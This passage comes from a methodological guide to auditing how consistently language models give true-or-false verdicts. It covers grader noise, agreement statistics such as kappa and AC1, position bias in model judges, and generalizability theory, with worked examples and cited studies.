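Grader noise distorts counts of unanimous claims much more. Suppose a grader misreads 2.3 percent of answers at random, and the model always answers "true". The chance that all ten verdicts on a claim are recorded as "true" is 0.977^10, or 79 percent, so the audit will wrongly count about 21 percent of claims as inconsistent. With 20 runs, this rises to 37 percent. Real misreadings cluster on borderline answers, so this error will be less common for claims with clear answers and more common for claims with hedged answers.

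If the grader misreads "true" as "false" as often as the reverse, with probability e, the auditor can correct for it:

corrected p = (measured p − e) / (1 − 2e)

For e = 0.023 and a measured p of 0.90, the corrected p is 0.92. This lowers the disagreement rate from 0.18 to 0.15, so the grader caused about a sixth of the apparent noise.

Repeated grading finds only the errors that vary. If a grader always treats "this is widely believed" as "true", it will make the same mistake every time, and repetition won't reveal it. People therefore need to classify a sample of the answers, including plenty of hedged ones, without seeing the grader's verdicts. Dutta and colleagues compared their grader for the film questions with human labels and found an F1 score of 0.82. A score of 1 would mean that the grader missed no cases and raised no false alarms.

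Searching the text for keywords gives the same result every time but can be badly wrong. One of the studies that Żatuchin re-analysed searched for the company name EY but ignored capitals and word boundaries, so it also matched words such as "they". It found EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers, while the corrected search found it in 437. A search for "true" will also find "untrue" and "not true".

### Design errors

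Most mistakes in an audit push the result in a predictable direction:

| Design error | The model looks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using temperature zero or a fixed seed when users get sampled answers | steadier | It removes the random draws that users are exposed to |
| Asking again in the same conversation | steadier | The model can see its earlier answer and repeat it |
| Calling a claim stable after three or five matching runs | steadier | Small samples often miss the rarer verdict |
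| Letting easy claims dominate | steadier | Their p is close to 0 or 1 |
| Dropping refusals and answers of "uncertain" | steadier | Only the answers that agree remain |
| Comparing texts instead of verdicts | noisier | Two different texts can support the same verdict |
| Collecting claims from complaints about contradictions | noisier | People report the conflicts and not the steady answers |
| Adding runs until a contradiction appears | noisier | With enough runs, almost any claim will produce one |
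| Allowing only "true" or "false" | often noisier | A model that would have answered "uncertain" has to guess |
| Combining runs from before and after an update or a news event | noisier | A single change in p looks like constant wavering |

Comparing the first half of the runs with the second half will often reveal the last of these errors. If a claim gets 19 "true" verdicts in the first 20 runs and 6 in the next 20, something probably changed, and the log should help you find out what. Żatuchin's protocol includes such a check for every question.

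Errors in the analysis software can push the result either way. The first version of Żatuchin's paper reported reliability figures that came from invented data, because a later step in the program had replaced the real study files with the output of a test generator. Another result relied on a field that counted how often the word "Research" appeared in each answer. An auditor can catch many such mistakes by feeding the finished software made-up answers with a known p, such as 90 "true" and 10 "false", and checking that it returns 0.9. The made-up answers should then go in a separate folder, and someone should read a few dozen of the real answers alongside their recorded verdicts.

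## Choosing and reading an agreement statistic

A finished audit is a table with a row for each claim and a column for each run. Suppose k of the K runs on a claim return "true" and the others return "false". The usual estimate of that claim's disagreement rate is

2k(K − k) / (K(K − 1))

The share of conflicting pairs is 0.47 when 7 of 10 runs give the verdict "true". This statistic is unbiased, meaning that it averages out at the real rate over many audits, however few runs each audit has. With only two runs it must be either 0 or 1, which is useless for judging one claim, but an average over several hundred claims will still be about right.

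Several statistics measure agreement across a whole set of claims, most of which statisticians developed for human raters. They can give very different scores for the same data. One table of verdicts discussed below scores 0.92, 0.29 or 0.91, depending on the measure.

### What the statistics measure

Raw agreement is 1 minus the average disagreement rate, or the chance that two runs on a randomly chosen claim match. It can be high for an uninteresting reason. A program that ignores the claim and returns "true" at random 94 percent of the time will match itself in 0.94² + 0.06² = 89 percent of pairs. Most other measures therefore subtract the agreement one would expect by chance:

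coefficient = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate chance agreement. Suppose one rater calls 80 percent of claims true and another calls 50 percent true.

- Cohen's kappa compares two raters and uses each one's own share of each verdict. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50.
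- Fleiss's kappa works for any number of raters and pools their verdicts first. The pooled share of "true" is 65 percent, so chance agreement is 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545. With two raters, this is the same as an older measure called Scott's pi.
- Krippendorff's alpha also pools the verdicts. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It allows for missing verdicts and can treat some conflicts as worse than others. On a large, complete table of unordered categories, it is almost identical to Fleiss's kappa.
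- Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters agree by chance only when they are uncertain. With two categories, chance agreement is 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.455, and it can never exceed 0.5.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) applies to numerical answers, such as the probabilities a model gives when asked how likely a claim is. It is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between claims. Coding "true" as 1 and "false" as 0 makes the simplest version of the ICC practically the same as Fleiss's kappa, so kappa also measures a share of variance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, defines reliability in general as this kind of share. Generalizability coefficients extend the idea to several sources of variation at once.

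None of this requires much programming. An R package computes most of these coefficients from one table, with confidence intervals. In an example from its documentation, two people classified 100 pregnancies into three types, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 and an AC1 of 0.85.

### Matching the statistic to the comparison

Repeated runs of one model are interchangeable, so Cohen's kappa is a slightly wrong choice for them. It treats each column of the table as a separate rater with its own leaning toward one verdict. If two runs conflict on 8 claims out of 100, Cohen's kappa depends on which verdict is in which column for those 8 claims. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha don't have this problem, and they also suit human raters whose identity doesn't matter, such as a pool of crowd workers.

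An auditor comparing named models or human fact-checkers usually wants to know which ones differ. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha for the whole group of models, Cohen's kappa for each pair, and raw agreement alongside both. It includes raw agreement because alpha and kappa are hard to interpret when nearly all the verdicts are the same.

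| Comparison | Statistic, alongside raw agreement |
|---|---|
| One model, repeated runs | Fleiss's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Interchangeable human raters | The same, with alpha if some verdicts are missing |
| Two named models, or a model and a fact-checker | Cohen's kappa, with each one's share of "true" |
| Several named models | Alpha for the group and Cohen's kappa for each pair |
| Stated probabilities from repeated runs | One-way ICC |
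| Stated probabilities from named models | Two-way ICC for absolute agreement |

Cohen's kappa should be reported with each rater's share of "true" verdicts, because it adjusts for differences in how often the raters say "true". Suppose a fact-checker calls 50 of 100 claims true, and a model calls those same 50 true and another 30 as well. They agree on 70 claims, and Cohen's kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. If chance agreement were calculated from their pooled verdicts instead, the result would be 0.34. Neither figure shows that the model said "true" in all 30 disagreements, which is probably the most important fact about this model.

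An ICC can measure either consistency or absolute agreement. Suppose model A gives three claims probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and model B gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The ICC for consistency is 1 because the gap between the models is constant, but the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.82 because it includes that gap. The gap matters for factual claims, so absolute agreement is the better choice. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, uses the absolute-agreement version for its two annotators.

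An ICC can describe the reliability of one verdict or of an average, and the average is usually more reliable. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), alpha for a single annotator's grade was 0.571, below the level that Krippendorff regards as reliable. The ICC for a panel's average grade was 0.802, conventionally "good". Both figures are correct. If one grade has reliability r, the average of k grades has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so three grades with r = 0.571 give 0.80. A user who asks a chatbot once gets a single verdict, so an audit that reports only the reliability of an average will overstate how reliable the product is for that user.

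Verdicts sometimes have an order, with "uncertain" between "true" and "false". Weighted kappa and the ordinal form of alpha treat a conflict between "true" and "uncertain" as less serious than one between "true" and "false". With the common quadratic weights, the first conflict counts a quarter as much as the second. "Declined" does not fit on this scale, so the auditor should analyse refusals separately.

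### The same disagreement with two different kappas

Take 100 claims with two runs each. In a lopsided set, both runs return "true" on 90 claims, both return "false" on 2, and they conflict on 8, with the "true" verdict equally often in either run. Raw agreement is 0.92. Each run calls 94 percent of the claims true, so chance agreement for kappa is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, and

kappa = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

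Chance agreement for AC1 is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, and

AC1 = (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91

In a balanced set, both runs return "true" on 46 claims and "false" on 46, and they conflict on 8, as often as in the lopsided set. Chance agreement is now 0.5 by both methods, so kappa and AC1 are both (0.92 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.84.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. It is less puzzling if one rewrites the formulas for two categories. Let D be the disagreement rate, and let E be the disagreement rate one would get by pairing verdicts from randomly chosen claims. Then

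kappa = 1 − D / E and AC1 = 1 − D / (1 − E)

In the lopsided set, D is 0.08 and E is only 0.113. Two verdicts on the same claim conflict nearly as often as two verdicts on unrelated claims, so the model is not very consistent about which claims it marks false. In the balanced set, D is also 0.08, but that is small compared with an E of 0.5.

The lopsided set contains 12 "false" verdicts, of which 4 come from the two claims where both runs returned "false". So if a user is told "false", the chance that another run would also return "false" is 4/12, or 33 percent. In the balanced set, it is 92/100, or 92 percent. A user who has just received the rarer verdict would surely want to know this, but raw agreement of 0.92 does not show it.

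Kappa is also fragile when one verdict is rare. Moving just a few claims between "agreed true" and "agreed false" changes it a great deal:

| Agreed true | Agreed false | Conflicting | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 0 | 8 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.91 |
| 90 | 2 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 89 | 3 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| 70 | 22 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 46 | 46 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

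The approximate 95 percent confidence interval is −0.07 to 0.65 for the kappa of 0.29, and 0.73 to 0.95 for the balanced set. To get such intervals from real data, an auditor can repeatedly draw claims at random from the audit, with replacement, and recalculate the statistic each time. Each claim drawn should include all its runs, because a claim's difficulty affects all of them.

### How far to trust AC1

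Many researchers prefer AC1 because of the paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend using it in every case. Their three evaluators classified 57 medical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or whole communities, and nearly all had randomised individuals. Kappa was 0.042, with a confidence interval from −1 to 1, and AC1 was 0.881. The paper reports observed agreement of 0.842, which seems to be the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed. The paper's own formula counts agreeing pairs of evaluators, which gives 0.895.

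The choice of statistic can change which pair of raters appears to agree more. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, applies both measures to diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. One pair of clinicians had a kappa of 0.600 and an AC1 of 0.840. Another pair had a higher kappa, 0.737, but a lower AC1, 0.820.

However, AC1 can be high even for a program that ignores the claim. The program described earlier, which returns "true" at random 94 percent of the time, has a kappa of 0, as it should, because it cannot tell one claim from another. Its AC1 is 1 − 0.113/0.887 = 0.87. The model in the lopsided set scored 0.91, so a high AC1 is weak evidence that a model is doing more than following a general leaning toward one answer.

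This is why the usual verbal labels are risky. Landis and Koch proposed that values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate" agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect", the label that the random program's agreement would receive. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they admitted these boundaries were arbitrary. Landis and Koch also devised the labels for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1.

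A low kappa can therefore be a real finding, though researchers often treat it as a statistical artifact. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), expert reviewers agreed on whether an answer was free of hallucinations for 74 percent of answers, yet Fleiss's kappa was negative. The paper attributes this to the paradox and relies on AC1. But a negative kappa also means that the reviewers showed no sign of agreeing on which answers contained hallucinations, which the review was meant to find. Only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, so the safest reading is that there were too few problem answers to measure agreement about them.

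When all verdicts are identical, kappa is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, so researchers have to adopt a convention. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed in all 14 cases. Other researchers set kappa to 1. An auditor should write "undefined" and report the raw agreement, especially before averaging kappa over many questions.

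Raw agreement, kappa and AC1 have similar values when the verdicts are accurate and about evenly divided. *DistressBench* (2026), which evaluates how models support people in crisis, found a kappa of 0.614 and an AC1 of 0.623 for the one criterion that answers met about 45 percent of the time. The two coefficients were far apart on criteria that answers almost always or almost never met.

An audit of repeated runs could usefully report the lopsided set this way: "Two runs gave the same verdict on 92 percent of claims. When one run returned 'false', the other did so 33 percent of the time. The model called 94 percent of claims true, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.29 (−0.07 to 0.65)." The auditor can add AC1 for comparison with other studies. If a report gives one coefficient and the share of each verdict, readers can often calculate the other figures. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators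 answered "yes" to one question 11.8 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.411. The expected disagreement E is then 0.208, so the observed disagreement D is 0.589 × 0.208 = 0.12, and raw agreement must have been about 88 percent.

### Comparing a model with human fact-checkers

A kappa of 0.60 between a model and a fact-checker is hard to judge without knowing how well fact-checkers agree with each other. If two fact-checkers reach only 0.55, we can hardly expect more from the model. The two kappas must be measured under the same conditions for this comparison to be valid, but often they are not.

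Suppose three fact-checkers and a model are each right on 80 percent of true-or-false claims, and their errors are independent. Two fact-checkers will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of claims. The majority of the three is right on 89.6 percent, so the model will agree with the majority on 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 74 percent. Comparing these two figures makes the model look six points better than the fact-checkers, although all four are equally accurate.

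*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found effects like this in research that uses models to grade software documentation. On one task, GPT-4's lead over humans on contested items shrank when the researchers also scored a held-out human against the pooled ratings. Across three benchmarks, the best model judges scored below a matched human overall. The paper recommends reporting the matched human's score beside the model's, separately for items on which humans agree and items on which they disagree.

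The same problem can arise on the model's side. In *DistressBench*, the average kappa was 0.732 between a judging panel and individual clinicians, and 0.640 among the clinicians themselves. Part of that difference may come from using a panel, since combining several judges removes some of their noise. An auditor who wants to know how a chatbot's users fare should compare single runs with single fact-checkers and average the result over the runs.

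### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

All these statistics apply to the verdict alone. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) examined whether a model that repeats its verdict also repeats its reasons. Four models, ranging from 8 billion to more than 400 billion parameters, wrote employee performance reviews and career statements from 80 invented profiles. The same four models then judged all 320 texts by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text had at most 200 words or a constructive tone, and giving a short justification for each answer. Every judge assessed every text 90 times at temperature zero.

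The verdicts hardly ever changed, with average agreement between 99.3 and 99.99 percent depending on the type of text and question. To compare the justifications, Shergadwala extracted the central number, quotation or assertion from each, used software to group those with the same meaning, and recorded the share in the largest group. That share was 19 percent for the word limit on performance reviews. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and answer "yes" both times. The share was usually above 90 percent for questions about whether a text mentioned specific items from the profile, such as a named strength. It ranged from 35 to 83 percent for questions of tone and style.

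Some of this instability is harmless. Word counts of 185 and 192 are both under 200, so a judge with a rough idea of the length can be right every time. Two runs that quote different energetic verbs as evidence of an energetic style do not contradict each other. The grouping was also strict, because it had to distinguish 155 from 156. But the invented word counts are a problem for anyone who reads the justification as a record of how the judge reached its verdict. The study did not measure accuracy, and a judge that always approves would have perfect agreement. *The Stability Trap* itself raises the possibility that judges were inventing reasons for a default "yes".

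The same study contains an extreme case of the kappa paradox. On whether a headline began with an active verb, the judges agreed with themselves 99.8 percent of the time, yet Fleiss's kappa was only 0.523, while AC1 was 0.996. Shergadwala set kappa to 1 wherever the verdicts were unanimous, so the study's average kappas depend partly on that choice.

An auditor of factual verdicts can borrow the idea by recording the main reason for each verdict. Suppose a model calls a claim false in all ten runs. The reason is a wrong date in four runs, a wrong person in three, and an event that never happened in the other three. Agreement on the verdict is 1, but agreement on the reason, across the 45 pairs of runs, is (6 + 3 + 3) / 45 = 0.27. Some of the explanations must be wrong, because an event that never happened has no correct date.

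### Consistent judges with a position bias

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest study of agreement statistics for model judges so far. It covers 21 models from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments collected in March and April 2026. The models chose the better of two answers on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with human preferences, JudgeBench has 350 in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

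For 17 of the models, the researchers repeated each comparison three to five times with caching switched off. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure test-retest reliability, a judge's agreement with itself, which averaged 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench. They also swapped the order of the two answers to see whether the judge favoured a position. An unbiased judge should choose each position half the time over both orders.

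Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest test-retest reliability of any judge on MT-Bench, at 0.992. It also had the strongest position bias, with one position winning about 69 percent of the time. Swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 19 percent of MT-Bench comparisons and 37 percent of JudgeBench comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a weaker bias, with one position winning about 62 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was also reliable, at 0.958, but had almost no position bias, and swapping changed only 4 percent of its MT-Bench verdicts.

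A measurement can be both highly reliable and strongly biased. A judge that always chose the answer shown first would give the same verdict every time, as long as the order stayed the same. A fact-checking model that favours the first option in "true or false" would also pass a repeated-run test that never changes the order. If it always picks the first option on 20 percent of claims and gives the same answer to the rest in either order, agreement is 1.00 within one order and 0.80 between the two orders.

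The overall measure of position bias can be low even when the order of the answers affects many verdicts, because preferences for the first and second positions cancel out. Minimax M2.7 had a bias of 0.02, meaning that one position won 52 percent of the time, but swapping the answers changed its verdict on 18 percent of MT-Bench comparisons. Some of those changes will be ordinary variation between runs. An auditor should report both the overall bias and the share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped.

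The models' rankings also depended heavily on the benchmark. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 came 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench. Part of the reason is that the models' kappas are close together on MT-Bench, from 0.376 to 0.511, while on JudgeBench they range from 0.271 to 0.875. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers on MT-Bench, with correlations below 0.011. They ran every model at temperature zero and suppressed or limited its reasoning where they could, so products that sample their answers or reason at length may behave differently.

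To validate a judge, they recommend reporting a chance-corrected coefficient, swapping the order of the answers, repeating each item at least three times and using at least two benchmarks. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, they also recommend checking that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable. The same advice applies to verdicts on factual claims, with the answer options reordered instead of the answers.

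### Ties and the gap between exact match and kappa

On MT-Bench, the models' exact match with human preferences was about 0.79 to 0.85, but their kappas were 34 to 41 percentage points lower. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap, the most striking figure in their study, to chance agreement. About half of it seems to arise instead because the two statistics treat ties differently.

Human raters on MT-Bench can choose answer A, answer B or a tie. Norman and colleagues leave out the comparisons that humans called a tie when they calculate exact match. Their discussion of kappa, by contrast, assumes three labels and a chance agreement of about one third. For Claude Opus 4.6, exact match was 0.848 and kappa was 0.489. With a chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.489 corresponds to a raw agreement of

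0.489 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 0.66

So about 19 of the 36 points between 0.848 and 0.489 would come from putting the ties back in, and about 17 from correcting for chance.

The original MT-Bench results support this reading. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that GPT-4 agreed with humans 66 percent of the time with ties included and 85 percent without them. Random judges would score 33 and 50 percent. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.49 with ties and 0.70 without. These kappas are inferred from the published figures, and the real chance agreement with ties may not be exactly one third.

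Balanced labels lower chance agreement. In the sets of 100 claims above, chance agreement for kappa was 0.50 in the balanced set and 0.89 in the lopsided one. Norman and colleagues also attribute the large gap on MT-Bench to its balanced labels, but they wrongly think that balance raises chance agreement.

RewardBench results are easier to interpret because the benchmark has only two labels and the researchers randomised the order of the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 had an exact match of 0.943 and a kappa of 0.879, a gap of only 6 points. The usual software for this benchmark always puts the preferred answer first, so the correct label is always "A" and kappa is exactly 0 for every judge, however accurate. Kappa is also 0 when an auditor tests a model only on false claims and calculates kappa against the answer key.

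Anyone comparing raw agreement with kappa should therefore check that both cover the same items and labels. In an audit of factual claims, the verdict "uncertain" is equivalent to a tie, so dropping it from raw agreement but keeping it in kappa would create the same artificial gap.

### Reliability and validity

Measurement specialists distinguish reliability, the consistency of a measurement, from validity, whether it measures the right thing. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, an example from Stanford AIMS Lab, is reliable but not accurate. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly separates a model judge's consistency with itself from its alignment with human judgment.

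No agreement statistic for repeated runs can show whether the answers are correct. In the balanced set of 100 claims, the model gave the same verdict twice on 92 claims and opposite verdicts on 8. One of the two answers on each of those 8 claims must be right, so 96 percent of all answers are correct if the 92 stable verdicts are all right, and 4 percent if they are all wrong. Raw agreement is 0.92 and kappa is 0.84 in both cases.

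Agreement with human fact-checkers is better evidence of validity, but it depends on the fact-checkers being right. If they and the model all relied on the same mistaken news report, they would agree perfectly and all be wrong. For the audit's claims with known answers, the auditor should therefore take those answers from primary records, such as an election result or the text of a law, and report accuracy on these claims separately from every measure of agreement.

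## Finding out which source contributes most

A disagreement rate doesn't show what causes the disagreement. Two users may get opposite verdicts because of random sampling, because they worded the question differently, or because different model versions answered them. Averaging over more runs reduces the effect of sampling but not the effects of wording or model version. An auditor who measures each source separately can tell which is worth testing with more queries.

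### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The book *Noise* describes two judges who sentence the same ten defendants. One judge may give longer sentences on average, which is level noise. The judges may also rank the ten cases differently, which is pattern noise. For example, the more lenient judge may be severe with repeat offenders. Either judge might also give a different sentence for the same case when tired, which is occasion noise.

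The split has a simple formula, which Wahid and colleagues give as

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

The formula includes occasion noise in pattern noise, so it has no separate term. Sibony and Sunstein think pattern noise is the largest source in many cases, and slides published by the National Academies also describe it as the largest.

For a language model, repeated runs of the same prompt show occasion noise. Different wordings act as different judges, and so do different model versions. One wording may draw more "true" verdicts than another across all claims (level noise), or it may do so only for certain claims (pattern noise). Suppose an auditor has run four claims many times in two wordings and knows each verdict probability:

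| Claim | Wording A | Wording B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Wording A averages 0.1 above the overall mean and wording B 0.1 below it, so the squared level noise is 0.1² = 0.01. If the wordings differed only in level, A would be 0.2 higher than B on every claim, but it is 0.6 higher on claim 2 and 0.2 lower on claim 3. Each entry for those two claims is 0.2 away from the value predicted from the wording and claim averages, and the entries for the other two claims match their predicted values exactly. The mean squared departure over all eight entries is 0.02, which is the lasting part of pattern noise. Occasion noise is the average of p(1 − p) over the same entries, or 0.17.

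The total is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.17 = 0.20. Doubling it gives 0.40, the average rate at which two users disagree when each picks one of the wordings at random. Occasion noise is the largest part, at 0.17, because most of these probabilities are far from 0 and 1. It would average out over enough runs, but the 0.03 that comes from the wording would remain.

Published definitions of pattern noise differ, and some count real differences between cases as noise. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) had people label sentences as plausible or implausible. One definition they report is the standard deviation of the sentences' average labels. Even when everyone agrees on every sentence, this "noise" is 0.49 if 60 of 100 sentences are judged plausible and 0.30 if 90 are. Kejriwal and colleagues point out this flaw and propose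 using the standard deviation of the sentences' standard deviations instead. That measure is 0 when everyone agrees, but by its formula it is also 0 when the labels split evenly on every sentence. Averaging the variance within each case, as in the example above, avoids both problems.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory extends this split to any number of sources. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, and researchers in education have long used it to study how raters, tasks and occasions affect test scores. Kishore (2026) explains in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* that researchers use the theory to assess how far a score from one set of conditions would carry over to other conditions they consider equally acceptable.

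The auditor first decides what the scores should tell apart, here the claims. Each condition that may vary, such as wording, run, day or model version, is a facet. The auditor then codes "true" as 1 and "false" as 0 and writes each verdict as a sum:

score = grand mean + claim + wording + claim-by-wording + run

- The grand mean is the overall share of "true" verdicts.
- The claim term is how much more or less often the model calls this claim true than the average claim. It represents real differences between claims, so it is not noise.
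- The wording term is a wording's general leaning, or level noise.
- The claim-by-wording term is the wording's particular effect on this claim, the lasting part of pattern noise.
- The run term is whatever is left, mainly occasion noise.

Each term except the grand mean has a variance, and if the terms are independent, these variances add up to the total variance of the verdicts.

The wordings must all ask the same question, and Kishore recommends that two experts confirm this before anyone collects data. Otherwise, one faulty wording can distort the estimate, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows. Messing tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with several versions of the instructions. One version left out the request to answer with a letter, so many answers ran too long and were cut off. Messing excluded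 that version; scoring the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7 percent to 70 percent.

### Estimating the components

Suppose an audit runs 200 claims in five wordings, twice each, which takes 2,000 queries. The auditor calculates four variances from the results and works upwards from the smallest unit. Each average still contains some noise from the levels below it, which has to come off:

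| Variance of | Observed | Noise to subtract | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated verdicts on one claim in one wording | 0.060 | none | run: 0.06 |
| Claim-and-wording averages, after removing the claim's and the wording's overall effects | 0.050 | 0.060 / 2 runs = 0.030 | claim-by-wording: 0.02 |
| Wording averages | 0.00525 | 0.050 / 200 claims = 0.00025 | wording: 0.005 |
| Claim averages | 0.170 | 0.050 / 5 wordings = 0.010 | claim: 0.16 |

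These components convert into disagreement rates. Two runs with the same wording disagree with probability 2 × 0.06 = 0.12. Two runs with different wordings disagree with probability 2 × (0.06 + 0.02 + 0.005) = 0.17. Varying the wording therefore adds 5 percentage points to the disagreement rate.

Real audits have gaps, such as refusals and dropped connections, and most analysts therefore use a linear mixed model, which estimates all the components at once. In the statistics language R, with the lme4 package, the command is

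`lmer(verdict ~ 1 + (1|claim) + (1|wording) + (1|claim:wording), data = audit)`

The program reports the run component as the residual variance. In Kishore's example, this method and the subtraction method gave the same values to three decimal places, and deleting 3 percent of the ratings at random changed no component by more than 0.001.

The number of wordings limits the precision much more than the number of queries does. With five wordings, the wording component of 0.005 has a 95 percent interval of about 0.002 to 0.043, assuming that wording effects are normally distributed. Kishore suggests using six to ten checked paraphrases, since they take little effort to write.

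An audit with one run per wording can't separate the run component from the claim-by-wording component. The auditor would get only their combined figure, 0.08, and couldn't predict how much extra runs would help.

### Comparing ways to spend the same queries

Once the components are known, the auditor can predict how dependable the average verdict on a claim would be under other designs. Generalizability theory calls this second step a decision study. Let W be the number of wordings and R the number of runs in each. The error in comparing one claim with another is

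relative error = claim-by-wording / W + run / (W × R)

The wording component is missing because a general leaning moves every claim by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. It does matter when the auditor needs the level itself, for example to decide whether p is above 0.5:

absolute error = relative error + wording / W

Each coefficient is the claim variance divided by the sum of claim variance and error. For one call, the relative coefficient is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.02 + 0.06) = 0.67. For ten runs of one wording, it is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.02 + 0.006) = 0.86, and for two runs of each of five wordings, it is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.004 + 0.006) = 0.94.

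| Design | Calls per claim | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 run | 1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 1 wording, 10 runs | 10 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 1 wording, unlimited runs | unlimited | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 5 wordings, 1 run each | 5 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 5 wordings, 2 runs each | 10 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 10 wordings, 1 run each | 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Five calls in five different wordings give a more reliable result than any number of calls in one wording, because repetition doesn't reduce the claim-by-wording component of the variation. Ten wordings run once each are slightly more reliable than five run twice each, but an audit that also estimates the components needs the second run of each wording.

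An auditor who repeats only one wording will mistake that wording's particular effect on each claim for a real difference between claims, because the effect is the same in every run. The auditor would calculate the reliability of a ten-run average as (0.16 + 0.02) / (0.16 + 0.02 + 0.006) = 0.97, but its reliability across other wordings would be only 0.86.

The 0.97 figure is right when the wording is fixed, as in a fact-checking app that always sends the model the same instructions. If users type their own questions, the wording is random, meaning that the tested wordings represent many others, and 0.86 applies. The same choice arises with model versions. In Kishore's example, treating the three models as fixed raises the relative coefficient for a design with four prompts from 0.93 to 0.98, but the result then applies only to those three models.

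Kishore's example shows a similar gap between agreement across runs and generalizability. It uses invented data in which three models rate 120 learners' written requests under four prompts, five times each. Krippendorff's alpha between runs was about 0.93 for a typical combination of prompt and model, but the relative generalizability coefficient for a single rating was 0.74. Five runs raised that coefficient only to 0.78, while four ratings, from two prompts on each of two models, raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances, so these numbers illustrate the method but aren't evidence about real models.

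### Yes-or-no verdicts

The linear model treats run noise as equally large for every claim, which is wrong for verdicts coded as 0 and 1. The variance between runs is p(1 − p), so it is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

Wording effects depend on p too. Suppose a rewording adds 1 to the log-odds of "true" for every claim. A claim at p = 0.50 moves to 0.73, while a claim at p = 0.95 moves only to 0.98. In the linear model, the rewording will appear to affect some claims much more than others, although it changes the log-odds of every claim equally.

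A logistic mixed model avoids this by adding up the terms on the log-odds scale:

logit Pr(true) = grand mean + claim + wording + claim-by-wording

This model has no separate run term, because the probability itself determines the variation between runs. The R function for fitting it is `glmer`, with the family set to binomial. Messing notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has developed a model of this general type for benchmark results.

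The choice of statistical model can change each source's share of the variance without changing which source contributes most. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, where each answer is right or wrong, differences between questions within a subject accounted for 72.2 percent of the variance in the linear model and 71.4 percent in the logistic model. The prompts accounted for 2.7 percent in the linear model and 6.1 percent in the logistic model.

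In the logistic model, if a claim gets the same verdict in every run, its log-odds could be any large number, so the estimate depends on the assumption that log-odds follow a normal curve across claims. That assumption fits badly when the verdicts on most claims almost never change between runs. The linear components are still correct as averages over the audited claims when every claim has the same number of runs in each wording, and they can be converted into disagreement rates. An auditor can reasonably report the linear components and use the logistic model to check whether a wording really affects some claims more than others. To predict disagreement rates for a different mix of claims, the auditor can simulate verdicts from the fitted logistic model.

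### Judges, prompts and repetition in real pipelines

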